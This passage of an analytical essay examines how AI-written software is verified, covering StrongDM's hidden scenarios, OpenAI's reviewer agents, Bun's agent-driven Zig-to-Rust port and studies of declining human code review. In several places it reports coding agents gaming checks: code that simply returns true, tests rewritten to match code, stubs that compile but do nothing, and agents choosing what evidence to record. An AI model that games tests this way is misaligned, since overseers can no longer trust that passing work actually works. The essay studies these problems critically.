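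The team first tried ordinary tests, and the agents soon found shortcuts. McCarthy gives the example of code that consists of `return true`. A function that should decide whether a user may open a file could always return true and still pass any test that tries only permitted users. An agent can also rewrite a test to match its code if the test is in the same repository.

The team's answer was to write scenarios, each describing something a user wants to do from beginning to end. A language model judges whether the software lets the user do it. In an invented example for this product, an employee moves from finance to sales, and by the next morning she can open the sales folder but not the payroll. StrongDM often keeps its scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them and so can't write code that handles only those cases. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the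 data that developers keep out of a model's training so they can test it on examples it hasn't memorised.

This protection probably weakens with use. Willison describes simulated users running through the scenarios constantly while the agents were still building the software. If the agents learn which scenarios failed, as they presumably must to improve, they gradually learn what the scenarios require. In the experiment Wu and colleagues report, repeated revision against the same tests made a pass less reliable. StrongDM could guard against this with a second set of scenarios whose results never reach the agents, but McCarthy doesn't mention one.

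### When 97% of runs satisfy the user

Some of StrongDM's software contains language models, so the same scenario can go well once and badly the next time. A single pass or fail would say little about it. The team therefore runs the scenarios many times and measures what McCarthy calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all observed runs

Suppose the online shop used this measure, with 1,000 runs:

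| Scenarios | Runs | Runs that satisfy | Satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and ordering goods | 700 | 700 | 100% |
| Changing a delivery | 240 | 240 | 100% |
| Getting a refund | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |

Overall satisfaction is 97%, but all 30 failures are refunds, and half of all refund runs fail. The total would still be 97% if the same 30 failures were spread evenly over the three groups, although the shop would have a very different problem.

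Overall satisfaction also depends on which scenarios the team chooses to run. If the shop adds another 1,000 ordering runs and all succeed, satisfaction rises to 98.5% without any change to the software. Reporting each group of runs separately would help, and so would a rule that no refund may go out twice, whatever the average. McCarthy doesn't say whether StrongDM does either.

The satisfaction measure depends on whose needs somebody has decided to count. In the table, the judge marked the double refunds as failures. A judge that checks only the customer's needs might not, because a customer who is refunded twice may be satisfied. Satisfaction would then be 100% even though the shop was losing money.

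### Copies of outside services

StrongDM's product has to work with other companies' services, which limit how often anyone can call them and may block an account that behaves oddly. The team therefore built simulated copies of Okta (which manages logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* describes how the team builds each copy from the service's published interface and from unusual behaviour the team has observed, then compares the copy with the live service until it finds no more differences.

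Coding agents do most of this work. As Willison understood it, the team gives an agent a service's full public documentation and has it write an imitation of the service. The goal is full compatibility with the service's popular client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to access it.

With the copies, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour, repeat a failure under identical conditions, and test faults that would be too dangerous to cause on a live service. For the online shop, a copy of the payment provider that sometimes confirmed late would have exposed the double refund.

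Somebody still has to know that the real provider sometimes behaves like this. A comparison with the live service finds differences only in the situations it covers, so finding no more differences depends on how thoroughly the team tested. Client libraries are good for checking whether requests and answers have the right form, but they probably reveal much less about timing, such as how long a removed permission keeps working.

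### Shared blind spots

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, which is about StrongDM, raises the main objection to both teams, that the same kind of technology writes the code and decides whether it works. Human testers are useful partly because they make different assumptions from the programmer. If the AI that writes the code and the AI that judges it have the same blind spots, more varied tests won't fully remove the risk that both miss the same fault.

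For example, suppose the agents introduce 100 faults and a judge misses 20% of the faults it is able to recognise. If it could recognise all of them, 20 would remain. If 40 of the faults come from a misunderstanding that the judge shares, it misses all 40 and another 12 of the remaining 60, so 52 remain. A second judge that shares the misunderstanding but otherwise makes independent mistakes would reduce the 12 to about 2 and still miss all 40.

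The experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues supports both the objection and part of StrongDM's answer to it. The tests caught more faults when the test writer was kept away from the faulty code, but they still missed most of the faults.

StrongDM's better answer is that not everything in its process comes from a model. According to StrongDM, people define the scenarios, and facts about how the live services behave come from the services themselves. Stanford Law School's claim that no human wrote the test therefore seems too strong. But McCarthy shows a screen for "synthetic scenario curation", which suggests that models draft at least some scenarios and people choose among them. Either way, a scenario about paying each refund once exists only if somebody thinks of it.

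The OpenAI team applies human judgement through the instructions for its reviewer agents. In his conference talk, Lopopolo describes a separate reviewer for each kind of expertise, such as reliability or front-end design. Each one uses documents in which the team's specialists describe good code. These documents give a reviewer some assumptions that the agent that wrote the code might not have had.

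The reviewers have limited power, however. At first, the coding agent acted on every comment, and some changes went through endless revision. Lopopolo told Latent Space that the team then instructed the reviewers to favour merging and to raise only fairly serious problems, and let the coding agent defer or reject their comments. This is a sensible way to prevent endless revision, but it allows the coding agent to merge a change even when a reviewer has found a real fault in it.

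In a later talk with the same title, Lopopolo says that an agent, like a colleague, should have to convince him that its change works, using evidence such as a video or logs. This is better than a bare claim, but the agent chooses what to record, so an agent that takes a timeout to mean no payment was made would record a successful retry.

People outside StrongDM have read some of its released code. Along with its account, the team published CXDB, a program of about 32,000 lines that stores agents' conversation histories. A commenter on Hacker News spent a few minutes on it and listed several likely faults, including places where the program ignores real errors and continues running. The commenter didn't know the program well enough to call any of them a definite bug. A team member thanked the commenter, promised to have agents work on the list and conceded that "human expertise can currently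 beat the models in general". One anonymous reading can't show that the faults harmed users, but it did identify problems the team thought worth fixing.

### The missing failure rates

Lopopolo reports lines of code, pull requests, users and speed, and estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. McCarthy reports the number of scenarios the team can run and says a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. He says the team uses its own tools daily, but he gives no satisfaction score for any product. Neither account gives the number of faults users found, the share of merged changes the team later reverted, or the number of incidents the changes caused.

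OpenAI's team probably has much of the data it would need to measure how often merged changes cause faults. Lopopolo recommends collecting every review comment, failed build and live error so that agents can study them each night. If the team counted the faults it traced to merged changes, sorted them by severity and divided by the number of changes, other teams could compare the result with their own. Until then, the claim that "corrections are cheap" rests on the impressions of the people doing the work. Those impressions may well be accurate, but Böckeler points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code.

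### The Friday clean-up

In its early months, OpenAI's team skipped reading code before the merge but spent a lot of time inspecting it afterwards. Lopopolo writes that the engineers used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". For three people, that is about 24 hours a week. At 3.5 pull requests per person per day, they produced around 50 a week, so the clean-up took nearly half an hour per pull request.

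Lopopolo's two accounts of those Fridays differ slightly. The article describes code that had drifted from the team's standards after it was merged. In the talk, he says the engineers worked on whatever had made pull requests difficult to merge that week, so they must have found some of the problems before merging. In both accounts, people looked at the agents' work and found faults that the existing checks had missed.

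The engineers then tried to avoid ever giving the same feedback twice. They sorted their complaints by kind of expertise and wrote down the standard that each complaint implied. Those documents became the instructions for the reviewer agents, and some standards became linter rules or tests. Many of the constraints that now replace human review therefore came from problems that people had found while reviewing code.

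Cleaning up by hand took too long as output grew, so Codex now does most of it. Scheduled tasks search for code that departs from the team's "golden principles", grade each part of the product and propose repairs. Lopopolo says a person can review most of these repairs in under a minute. According to Tessl, that person gives a thumbs up or down, and the next search uses the answer.

These searches are good at finding more examples of a fault that somebody has already described. The team has to learn about a new kind of fault in some other way, such as from a failed build, a live error or a complaint. A double refund might cause none of those for weeks, since the program reports success and the customer has no reason to complain.

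A new constraint can also be wrong. Lopopolo recommends a linter rule that requires a timeout and a retry around every network call, because missing retries have caused so many outages. In the online shop, that rule would reject code that sends a refund request only once. The agent would then add a retry to pass the linter. Unless the rule also required an idempotency key, it would spread the double-payment fault to every other payment in the program.

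One of the Latent Space hosts raised this worry about permanent rules in general, which might have exceptions nobody had thought of. Lopopolo replied that the agents may push back. They can dispute a reviewer's comment, but they have much less room to dispute a linter rule. Such rules apply everywhere at once, which Lopopolo counts as an advantage, but it is also a reason for a team that adds one to check what it does to the payments that customers actually receive.

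## Bun's translation from Zig to Rust

A translated program should be easier to check than the new software the OpenAI and StrongDM teams built, because the old program already shows how the new one should behave. In May 2026, coding agents supervised by one engineer translated Bun, a widely used tool for software developers, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how about 50 automated workflows converted 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. The Rust version has since gone into live use, and the team has published some of the faults found after the merge.

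Bun runs programs written in JavaScript and TypeScript outside a web browser, as the older Node.js does. It also installs the packages those programs need, runs their tests and bundles their files. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought the project in December 2025. For the translation, he used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so his employer had an interest in the result.

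His reason for the port was that Bun kept crashing and leaking memory. Zig requires programmers to manage memory themselves, and Bun's code often freed it too early, twice or never. Rust frees most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

### A standard to compare with

To test a new feature, somebody has to work out the right result for each input. In a translation, the right result is normally whatever the old program does, so any input can serve as a test. If the online shop translated its refund code into another language, it could run both versions on the same thousand simulated refunds and compare the results, without asking the manager what they should be. The comparison would not reveal that the code pays some refunds twice, because both versions would do so.

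Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. Sumner also asked for a mechanical translation that kept the same structure and changed behaviour as little as possible, so anyone could read a Zig file next to its Rust counterpart. He left most improvements to the code for later.

### Eleven days of porting

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a second file. Sumner read both documents, tried the method on three files, and then applied it to all 1,448.

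For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. The reviewers worked in separate conversations, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to look for ways the code was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a library an object to close later, but Rust would have freed the object immediately. The library would then have used freed memory and freed it a second time. The code compiled, but a reviewer caught the fault before the merge.

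At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once, and the standard for finishing a part rose as the port progressed:

| Stage | A part was finished when |
| --- | --- |
| Translating | Two agents had reviewed the file and another had applied their corrections |
| Compiling | The compiler reported no errors in that part of the code |
| Starting | Commands such as `bun test` ran without crashing |
| Testing | The test files passed, first on one machine and then on all six supported platforms |

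Agents sometimes met these standards in the wrong way. When Sumner asked them to clear about 16,000 compiler errors, some replaced the faulty functions with stubs that compiled but did nothing. Others added long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. He generally corrected the agents' instructions instead of the code they had written.

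In the first run on all the test machines, 972 test files failed. Two days later, only 23 did. On 14 May a build passed on all six platforms, including 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks on Debian Linux alone. Sumner merged the port that day. His chart shows that the four builds before the passing one had each failed on every platform, so the code he merged had only just started passing again.

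### What a person read

The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in 11 days, one person would have had to read 64 lines a minute, day and night. Sumner writes that he read a lot of the Rust side by side with the Zig. He also checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences and enforcing the guides. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running and tried a number of commands himself.

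He doesn't say how much of the code he read or how he chose it, so his reading, like Lopopolo's informal sample at OpenAI, gives no estimate of how many mistakes remained.

### From the merge to users

In May, Sumner was confident enough to commit to the Rust version, but not to release it. It first reached users through canary, Bun's preview channel, and then shipped in Claude Code on 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by searching his copy of Claude Code, where he found Bun version 1.4.0 when the latest public release was 1.3.14. The first stable Rust version came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge, with the announcement *Bun 1.4* (2026).

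According to Sumner, Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and "otherwise, barely anyone noticed". This is good evidence that the translation works for the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses. It provides little evidence about the rest, because Claude Code's users all run the same program, however many of them there are.

Prisma, which hosts TypeScript applications, had encountered memory leaks with the old version and database connections that did not recover after a paused machine resumed. It tested the Rust version for the same failures and, based on the results, decided to launch its public beta on canary. Prisma was an outside user trying to solve its own problems, but it chose the cases because the old version failed them, so they were much better suited to revealing improvements than new faults.

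### Two faults the tests missed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. He reports that all had been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, the kind of mistake that someone reading the two versions side by side is most likely to miss.

One bug involved assertions, which are statements that check a program's assumptions as it runs. Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside its brackets, but Rust's `debug_assert!` runs it only in debug builds, which programmers use during development. The compiler removes it from the release builds that users receive. In Bun's development server, the code inside the brackets also added a file to the records used for hot reloading, which updates a web page while a programmer edits its code. Release builds skipped that step, so hot reloading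 broke for some projects that use React, a library for building web pages.

A test on a debug build couldn't have caught this, because the step still ran there. A test on a release build could have caught it only by editing files in an affected kind of project and checking what happened to the page. The whole suite had passed, so it evidently had no such test, or never ran one on a release build.

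The other fault was an unfinished piece of translation. Bun keeps the long filenames it encounters in a shared list, which continues in extra blocks when it fills up. Each block held 2,048 names in the Zig version. The agent that translated this code set the size to 64 and noted in a comment that this was a placeholder until a later phase, but it was still there after the merge. The limit on filenames fell from about 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it.

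The tests passed because none of them used that many filenames. Writing a test that large to check one number would have been a lot of work, but somebody could have searched the code for comments marking unfinished work. The lower limit also exposed a mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code, in how it handled the last block. Probably few projects, if any, reached the last block when the limit was 8.4 million. The Rust version stopped with an error at that point, while the Zig version on macOS and Linux had no check there and would have written past the end of the list.

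### Why there is no defect rate

The count of 19 regressions includes only those the team knew about six weeks before the stable release. More people used Bun after that, and more faults appeared. In *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), the release notes of 4 September, the team labels at least 14 of the faults it fixed as regressions in 1.4.0. For instance, network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and on macOS, Bun could not find some servers whose addresses are available only from a company's private network.

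The notes don't show which of these faults came from the port, and Bun 1.4 also contained many new features and rewritten parts. One regression broke the conversion of a list that contains itself to text. Bun's embedded JavaScript engine probably handles that conversion, and the port did not translate the engine. The program's size also reflects a mixture of causes. Sumner reported that the first changes in the port made the macOS version 5.5 MB smaller, but Bun's figures for the stable release show it about 1 MB larger than the last Zig version.

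The volume of later work makes the causes still harder to separate. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, counts 15,800 commits (recorded edits) from a single bot account in the month before the release. So the public record doesn't support a defect rate for the port, such as 19 divided by a million lines. Comparing the 19 with the 128 old bugs that Sumner says the new version fixes would also be a mistake, because those bugs range from crashes to help text in the wrong colour.

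### Changed tests and other objections

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that some critics doubted the test results, saying the team had adapted some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner later reported "0 tests skipped or deleted", but that doesn't answer the objection, because a team can change what a test requires without skipping or deleting it.

Some changes to tests can be justified, though. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 nested levels and required an error instead of a crash. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the whole file without an error and failed the test. Raising the number of levels would be a fair correction. To answer the critics, somebody would have to check whether every test changed during the port is as strict as it was before.

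Others objected to faults that ordinary tests may not reveal. *Rust on My Bun* quotes the title of an issue reporting that the code "fails even the most basic miri checks". Miri runs Rust code and looks for undefined behaviour, meaning operations whose results the language doesn't guarantee. A program with undefined behaviour can pass every test and still fail when built with a different compiler version. *2026 W20* (2026), an unofficial digest of changes to Bun, reports that the team began running Miri on selected parts of the code in the week of the merge and fixed a serious memory fault in the process.

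That was a sensible response, but it came after the merge and covered only some of the code. In July, about 4% of the Rust code was still in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler allows operations it can't verify. Sumner expects the share to fall, but not to zero, because Bun will keep using libraries written in C and C++. The team has also begun feeding generated input to Bun's parsers around the clock. By July this had led to about 15 pull requests, which agents write and people review.

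The speed of the decision also drew criticism. Techzine reports that on 5 May Sumner called the fuss exaggerated and suggested that the new code might never become part of Bun. He merged it nine days later. He says he hadn't expected the experiment to work, but changed his mind when most tests passed and the Rust closely matched the Zig. Piirainen, a long-time user, complains that Sumner later announced the stable release for 7 July and then repeatedly postponed it. The delays frustrated users but gave the team six more weeks to find faults in the preview version.

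### Where the old program is no guide

Comparing Bun's two versions covers only the situations that somebody tries, as do StrongDM's comparisons with live services. Running both versions on a test machine without a private company network would not have shown the fault with server addresses. Timing is harder to compare because it varies between runs of the same program, so a difference of a few milliseconds may mean nothing.

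The old version was often the wrong standard for judging the new version's memory use. When Sumner had Bun bundle the same project 2,000 times, the Zig version ended up using 6,745 MB and the Rust version 609 MB. The Zig version leaked about 3 MB per run, and a perfectly faithful translation would have kept that leak. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley, who created Zig, is unimpressed by Sumner's early engineering in the language. Sumner doesn't blame Zig for Bun's bugs either, and says that other Zig users didn't have them.

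Users can also depend on behaviour that nobody intended as a feature. UTF-16, a way of storing text, uses bytes in pairs, so a file with an odd number of bytes is damaged. The Zig version ignored the extra byte, but the Rust version crashed until the team made it ignore the byte too. Bun 1.3 also ignored a meaningless option on one of its update commands, 1.4.0 treated it as an error, and *Bun v1.4.1* restored the old behaviour. Such an error would break a script that had worked for years, even though rejecting bad input is often good practice.

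Bun is meant to replace Node.js, so where the two behave differently, keeping Bun's old behavior may preserve a fault. Between versions 1.3 and 1.4, the team added 1,517 passing tests from Node.js's own suite, and some of those gains must have come from deliberately changing that behavior.

The team has since made a much more direct comparison for another port. In October it released a translation of Microsoft's TypeScript checker, which passed all 51,210 of the official conformance tests it ran. Sumner (2026) writes in *Bun v1.4.3* that these tests "aren't enough" for such a complex program. The team therefore ran the original and translated checkers on 72 popular open-source projects that it had deliberately misconfigured. Every error had to match in file, line, column and error code. Sumner's account of the Bun port describes no such comparison between the Zig and Rust versions. Running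 both on a few hundred real projects would be a good way to find any remaining differences, although a person would still have to decide which differences were faults.

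## A company where AI-written changes outgrew human review

Bun's translation had one engineer in charge and an old program to compare the new one with. At most software companies, many engineers make unrelated changes, with no older version to show what each change should do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one such company over 28 months, during which AI tools came to write most of its code. The company, which the researchers agreed not to name, sells customer-support software to businesses.

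In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company met that goal in April 2026, but by then people were reviewing a much smaller share of the code.

He and colleagues had the company's pull requests and AI-use logs, but not its issue tracker or release records. Their evidence therefore covers code until about two weeks after it was merged, and doesn't show which changes reached customers.

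### Comparing developers with themselves

The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The main estimates use the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. Of these, 451 started using Claude Code or Cursor, an AI code editor, and the other 113 had no logged use of either.

Early adopters were already opening far more pull requests than their coworkers before they used AI, so comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after adoption, and adjusted for the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, a factor of 1.5, while those coworkers' output rises by a factor of 1.2, the estimated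 effect of AI is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, or a 25% increase.

The preferred version of the model also lets the gain grow as a developer uses AI more:

log(pull requests) = developer + month + b × adopted + c × log(1 + earlier AI-written lines)

The developer term is each person's usual level. The month term covers whatever affected everybody that month, such as a holiday or the mandate itself. "Adopted" is 1 in months when the person used AI and 0 otherwise. The estimate for b is 0.11. Because the outcome is a logarithm, that multiplies output by e^0.11, a rise of about 12%. With the gain from accumulated use added, the total is 1.46 times the earlier output at April 2026 levels of use. The raw average per active developer rose more, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, but that includes growth covered by the month term.

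Developers chose when to adopt AI, so other changes at the same time could have raised their output. A developer might start on a new product and adopt AI in the same week, then open more pull requests because new products need many small additions. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which is evidence that it wasn't already rising, but this can't rule out a change in working habits that began at the same time. He and colleagues tested two such changes, splitting work into smaller pieces and working more days. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

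The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A simpler model with one step at adoption gives a rise of about 22%. Two stricter methods, which compare each adopter only with people who had not yet adopted, give about 14% and 18%, and neither result is significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. In the comparison group, 36 of the 113 "never-adopters" had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. Counting them as adopters makes the estimate larger.

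The figures on review have a different weakness. Most are company-wide trends with no similar company for comparison, so they can't rule out that the company would have bought review bots and asked less of its human reviewers even if output had stayed the same.

### Where the extra pull requests went

Pull requests with the company's AI label went from almost none to about 90% of the total. He and colleagues don't know exactly how the label gets attached. Over the same period, the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

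| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval but no written comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

Soon after the June 2025 announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. By the end, 32% of pull requests had no human review and 16% had no automated review, so AI reviewed at least half of the pull requests that people didn't.

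If the company once had 1,000 pull requests, it would later have had 3,100 over the same length of time. People would have commented on about 390 of the original 1,000 and about 650 of the 3,100. Approvals without comment would have gone from 500 to 1,550, and pull requests that no person reviewed from 110 to nearly 1,000. People did more reviewing in total, but nearly all of the growth was in pull requests that were approved without comment or not reviewed by a person. By the same arithmetic, the number of pull requests a reviewer actually dealt with appears to have risen by about 60%, since many of the extra ones never reached a person.

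The median reviewer's month fits this. Reviews with a comment stayed at about three, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

The company kept up with the growing volume by sending fewer changes through careful review, which had not become any faster. He and colleagues measured the time from first commit to merge that only the slowest tenth of merged pull requests exceeded. This threshold peaked near 66 hours as the volume grew, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests on which a person had commented, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the growth.

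### What a silent approval means

A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read the code. They may have found nothing wrong, or raised a problem in conversation. An AI reviewer may also have pointed out the obvious faults first, and the author may have fixed them before a person looked. Comment counts can't distinguish these cases from a reviewer clicking "approve" to clear a queue.

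In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied whether reviewers grow less careful with practice. They examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public projects during 2025, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Line-specific comments fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

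Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. I find that argument weaker than they do, because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to write than one who objects, whatever the reason for approving. They concede that reviewers may have been right to approve more, since all four agents they compared received updates during 2025 and the study had no measure of code quality.

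*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said that when they still had doubts about a pull request, they were more likely to withhold approval if it was AI-written than if it was human-written. These answers are self-reported, and someone can sincerely hold that view and still approve a change without comment when thirty others are waiting.

The company's 68% is high compared with public projects. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source code, receive no review at all. AI agents do most of the reviews that take place, and the people who take part are often telling an agent what to do next. A human comment is therefore not reliable evidence that someone checked the code either, since it may only be an instruction such as "now add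 the tests".

*Scaling Code Reviews*, a Salesforce report by Appajodu and Boyapati, describes how the volume of code from the business software company's engineering teams rose by about 30% and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Changes waited longer for review each quarter, but review time on the largest pull requests levelled off or fell. Review time should have risen with the size of the changes, and Appajodu and Boyapati conclude that reviewers were no longer meaningfully engaging with the largest ones.

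That may well be right, but it is the company's own account, and the article gives no figures for review time and no explanation of how Salesforce measured it. Review time could also have leveled off because the largest pull requests had come to contain more generated files, which reviewers can reasonably skim. The article also presents Prizm, a review tool that Salesforce built in response, so the company had a reason to describe the old process as failing. Prizm groups related edits by purpose, so a reviewer sees a server change next to the matching change to the screen, and it flags lines that look risky.

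### An AI reviewer's effect on maintainers

A company that hands review to software presumably expects its people to do less of it. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, tested this with GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, an AI system that comments on pull requests. Using 3,937 public projects written mainly in Python, they compared 689 maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who didn't, from March 2024 to February 2026. Their method closely resembles the one He and colleagues used.

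After adoption, maintainers dealt with about 10% more pull requests, and each had about 14% more review comments. The comment count may include Copilot's own comments, which somebody still has to read and act on or dismiss. Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month, then fell, eventually below the comparison group's level, while those from bot accounts kept growing.

Copilot's effect on speed also depended on who submitted the change. At any given moment, a person's open pull request was about 4% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it. For a bot's pull request with a Copilot review, the chance was about 21% lower. The advantage also shrank by about 2% each time the number of added lines doubled. That matters for a company like the one He and colleagues studied, where pull requests were growing.

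"Bot" here means any automated account, including many that follow fixed rules and use no AI. A change written by a developer's coding agent counts as human if the developer submits it. The result for bots is therefore weak evidence about coding agents.

Maintainers also chose when to turn Copilot on. Xu and colleagues interpret the first-month jump as contributors responding to the new reviewer, but maintainers might have turned it on because they expected a busy month. The study excludes the pull request on which Copilot first appeared, but this removes only part of the problem.

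The "maintenance burden" in the title is the work of handling submissions. Xu and colleagues did not follow the code after the merge, so their results don't show whether Copilot-reviewed changes needed fewer repairs later. If Copilot catches faults that people would have missed, 14% more comments could be worthwhile.

### The test for later repairs

He and his colleagues did look for repairs after the merge. For each change merged after the June 2025 announcement, they checked whether its author opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. They compared AI-labelled changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change.

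| Within seven days, the same author opened | Base rate | Extra after an AI-labelled change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bug fix | 45.5% | 5.3 percentage points |
| A new feature | 58.0% | 4.8 percentage points |

The 5.3-point rise in fixes probably reflects people opening more pull requests of every kind in the weeks when they rely on AI. Faults in changes should lead their authors to open more fixes but not more features, and the second row shows that features rose by nearly the same amount.

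He and colleagues put the difference between the two effects at 0.3 points (p = 0.78), but subtracting the reported effects, 5.3 and 4.8, gives 0.5. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy, because the unrounded effects must differ by at least 0.4, so the 0.3 must come from a separate calculation. That calculation may include a control they mention for how many pull requests other than fixes the author opened afterwards, which could easily move the estimate by 0.2 points. This is a guess, because they don't write out the model that produced the difference.

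It makes little practical difference which number is right. A p-value of 0.78 means that if AI-labelled changes needed no extra fixes, chance would produce a gap at least this large 78% of the time. It also implies a standard error of about 1 point, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 points below zero to a little over 2 points above it. The result after 14 days was similar, at 0.6 points with p = 0.63.

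Two points matters more than the base rate of 45.5% suggests, because the test counts any fix in the repository, related or not. If 2 in every 100 AI-labelled changes contained an extra fault that the author repaired within the week, the measured rate would rise by only about 1.1 points, because in nearly half of those cases the author would have opened some fix that week anyway. The study could easily miss a rise that small, even though it would represent 200 extra faults in every 10,000 changes.

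The test also leaves out fixes made by anyone other than the author, in another repository, or more than two weeks later. It identifies fixes from titles and branch names, and a third of the company's pull requests fit none of the categories. He and his colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems fair.

### Why a flat rate is hard to interpret

The company's revert rate, the share of all pull requests that are themselves reverts, stayed about level and even declined slightly. This rate does not measure what share of AI-written changes somebody later undid, and it falls whenever other work grows faster than reverts do. By the study's estimates, AI use had multiplied a developer's total output by 1.8 and reverts by 1.4 by April 2026. A developer who once opened 100 pull requests, including 2 reverts, would now open 180, including 2.8 reverts. The revert rate would drop from 2% to about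 1.6% even though the developer was undoing more changes.

Bug fixes grew faster than any other kind of work, by a factor of 2.6. Some of that growth may not be real, because AI tools write more regular titles, which makes fixes easier to recognise. Developers may also have finally had time for old bugs, which would be good news. Without the issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

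Even a perfect count of repairs would leave a further problem, because a repair requires a fault and somebody who notices it. Here are two invented companies, with 1,000 merged changes each:

| | Faulty changes | Share noticed and repaired | Repairs | Faults left in place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful review | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Mostly silent approval | 80 | 25% | 20 | 60 |

Both rows have a repair rate of 2%, so a company that moved from the first to the second would see a flat line on its dashboard while the number of faults in its code tripled. The two changes could plausibly happen together, since a reviewer who reads less carefully lets more faults through and also knows the code less well when something odd turns up later. But the line would also be flat if the company had stayed in the first row because the AI-written code was as sound as the old code.

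Some faults get noticed no matter who reviewed the change. If customers can't log in, they complain within minutes, and a team will often undo the latest change before it knows the cause. A large increase in faults of that kind would probably have raised the revert rate, so I think He and colleagues can reasonably conclude that the results are evidence against "a sudden drop in quality". The results are much weaker evidence about faults that are harder to notice, like the shop's double refund.

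A revert rate can also fall because agents have made corrections easier, as at OpenAI, so a team has less reason to undo the whole change. Developers may also have given AI the safer tasks, at least early on. By the end, about 90% of changes carried the label, so there was little room to reserve the safer tasks for AI, but the remaining 10% were a small and probably unusual group to compare them with.

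Records of live failures would help narrow this down. According to Appajodu and Boyapati, Prizm monitors defects and incidents in Salesforce's live systems and looks for patterns that review should have caught earlier. They don't report how many such patterns it has found, and the method starts from failures that a person or an alarm has already detected. To estimate the last column of the table, a company would also have to inspect merged changes that nobody has complained about.

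## What happens to AI-written code after it is merged

He and colleagues could follow the company's changes for only two weeks after the merge. Public projects publish their full history, so researchers can follow each merged line for months and see which later commit changed it. Several studies did this in 2026, but they don't show which merged lines the projects released or whether any caused trouble for users.

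Some researchers found that AI-written code lasts longer than human code, others that it lasts about as long, and others that it doesn't last as long. Much of the disagreement comes from how they counted.

### How researchers follow a line

Git, which records most projects' history, can show which lines each commit added and removed. A researcher takes the lines a pull request added and searches later commits for any that edit or delete them. If no commit edits or deletes a line before the study ends, that line has survived so far.

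The researcher has to recognise a line after it moves. Suppose an agent writes line 40 of the online shop's refund file, and a programmer later inserts ten lines above it. The agent's line is now line 50, but its text is unchanged. A program that checks line 40 again finds different text and wrongly records a modification. It's safer to follow the line itself through moves and renamed files. Git's "blame" command makes this possible by tracing each line to the commit it came from.

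*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested both methods against 299 lines whose history was read by hand. Only about 36% of the modifications that the line-number method reported were real, compared with about 99% for the method that follows the line itself. The second method still missed about 7% of real modifications, often because the file contained an identical line elsewhere.

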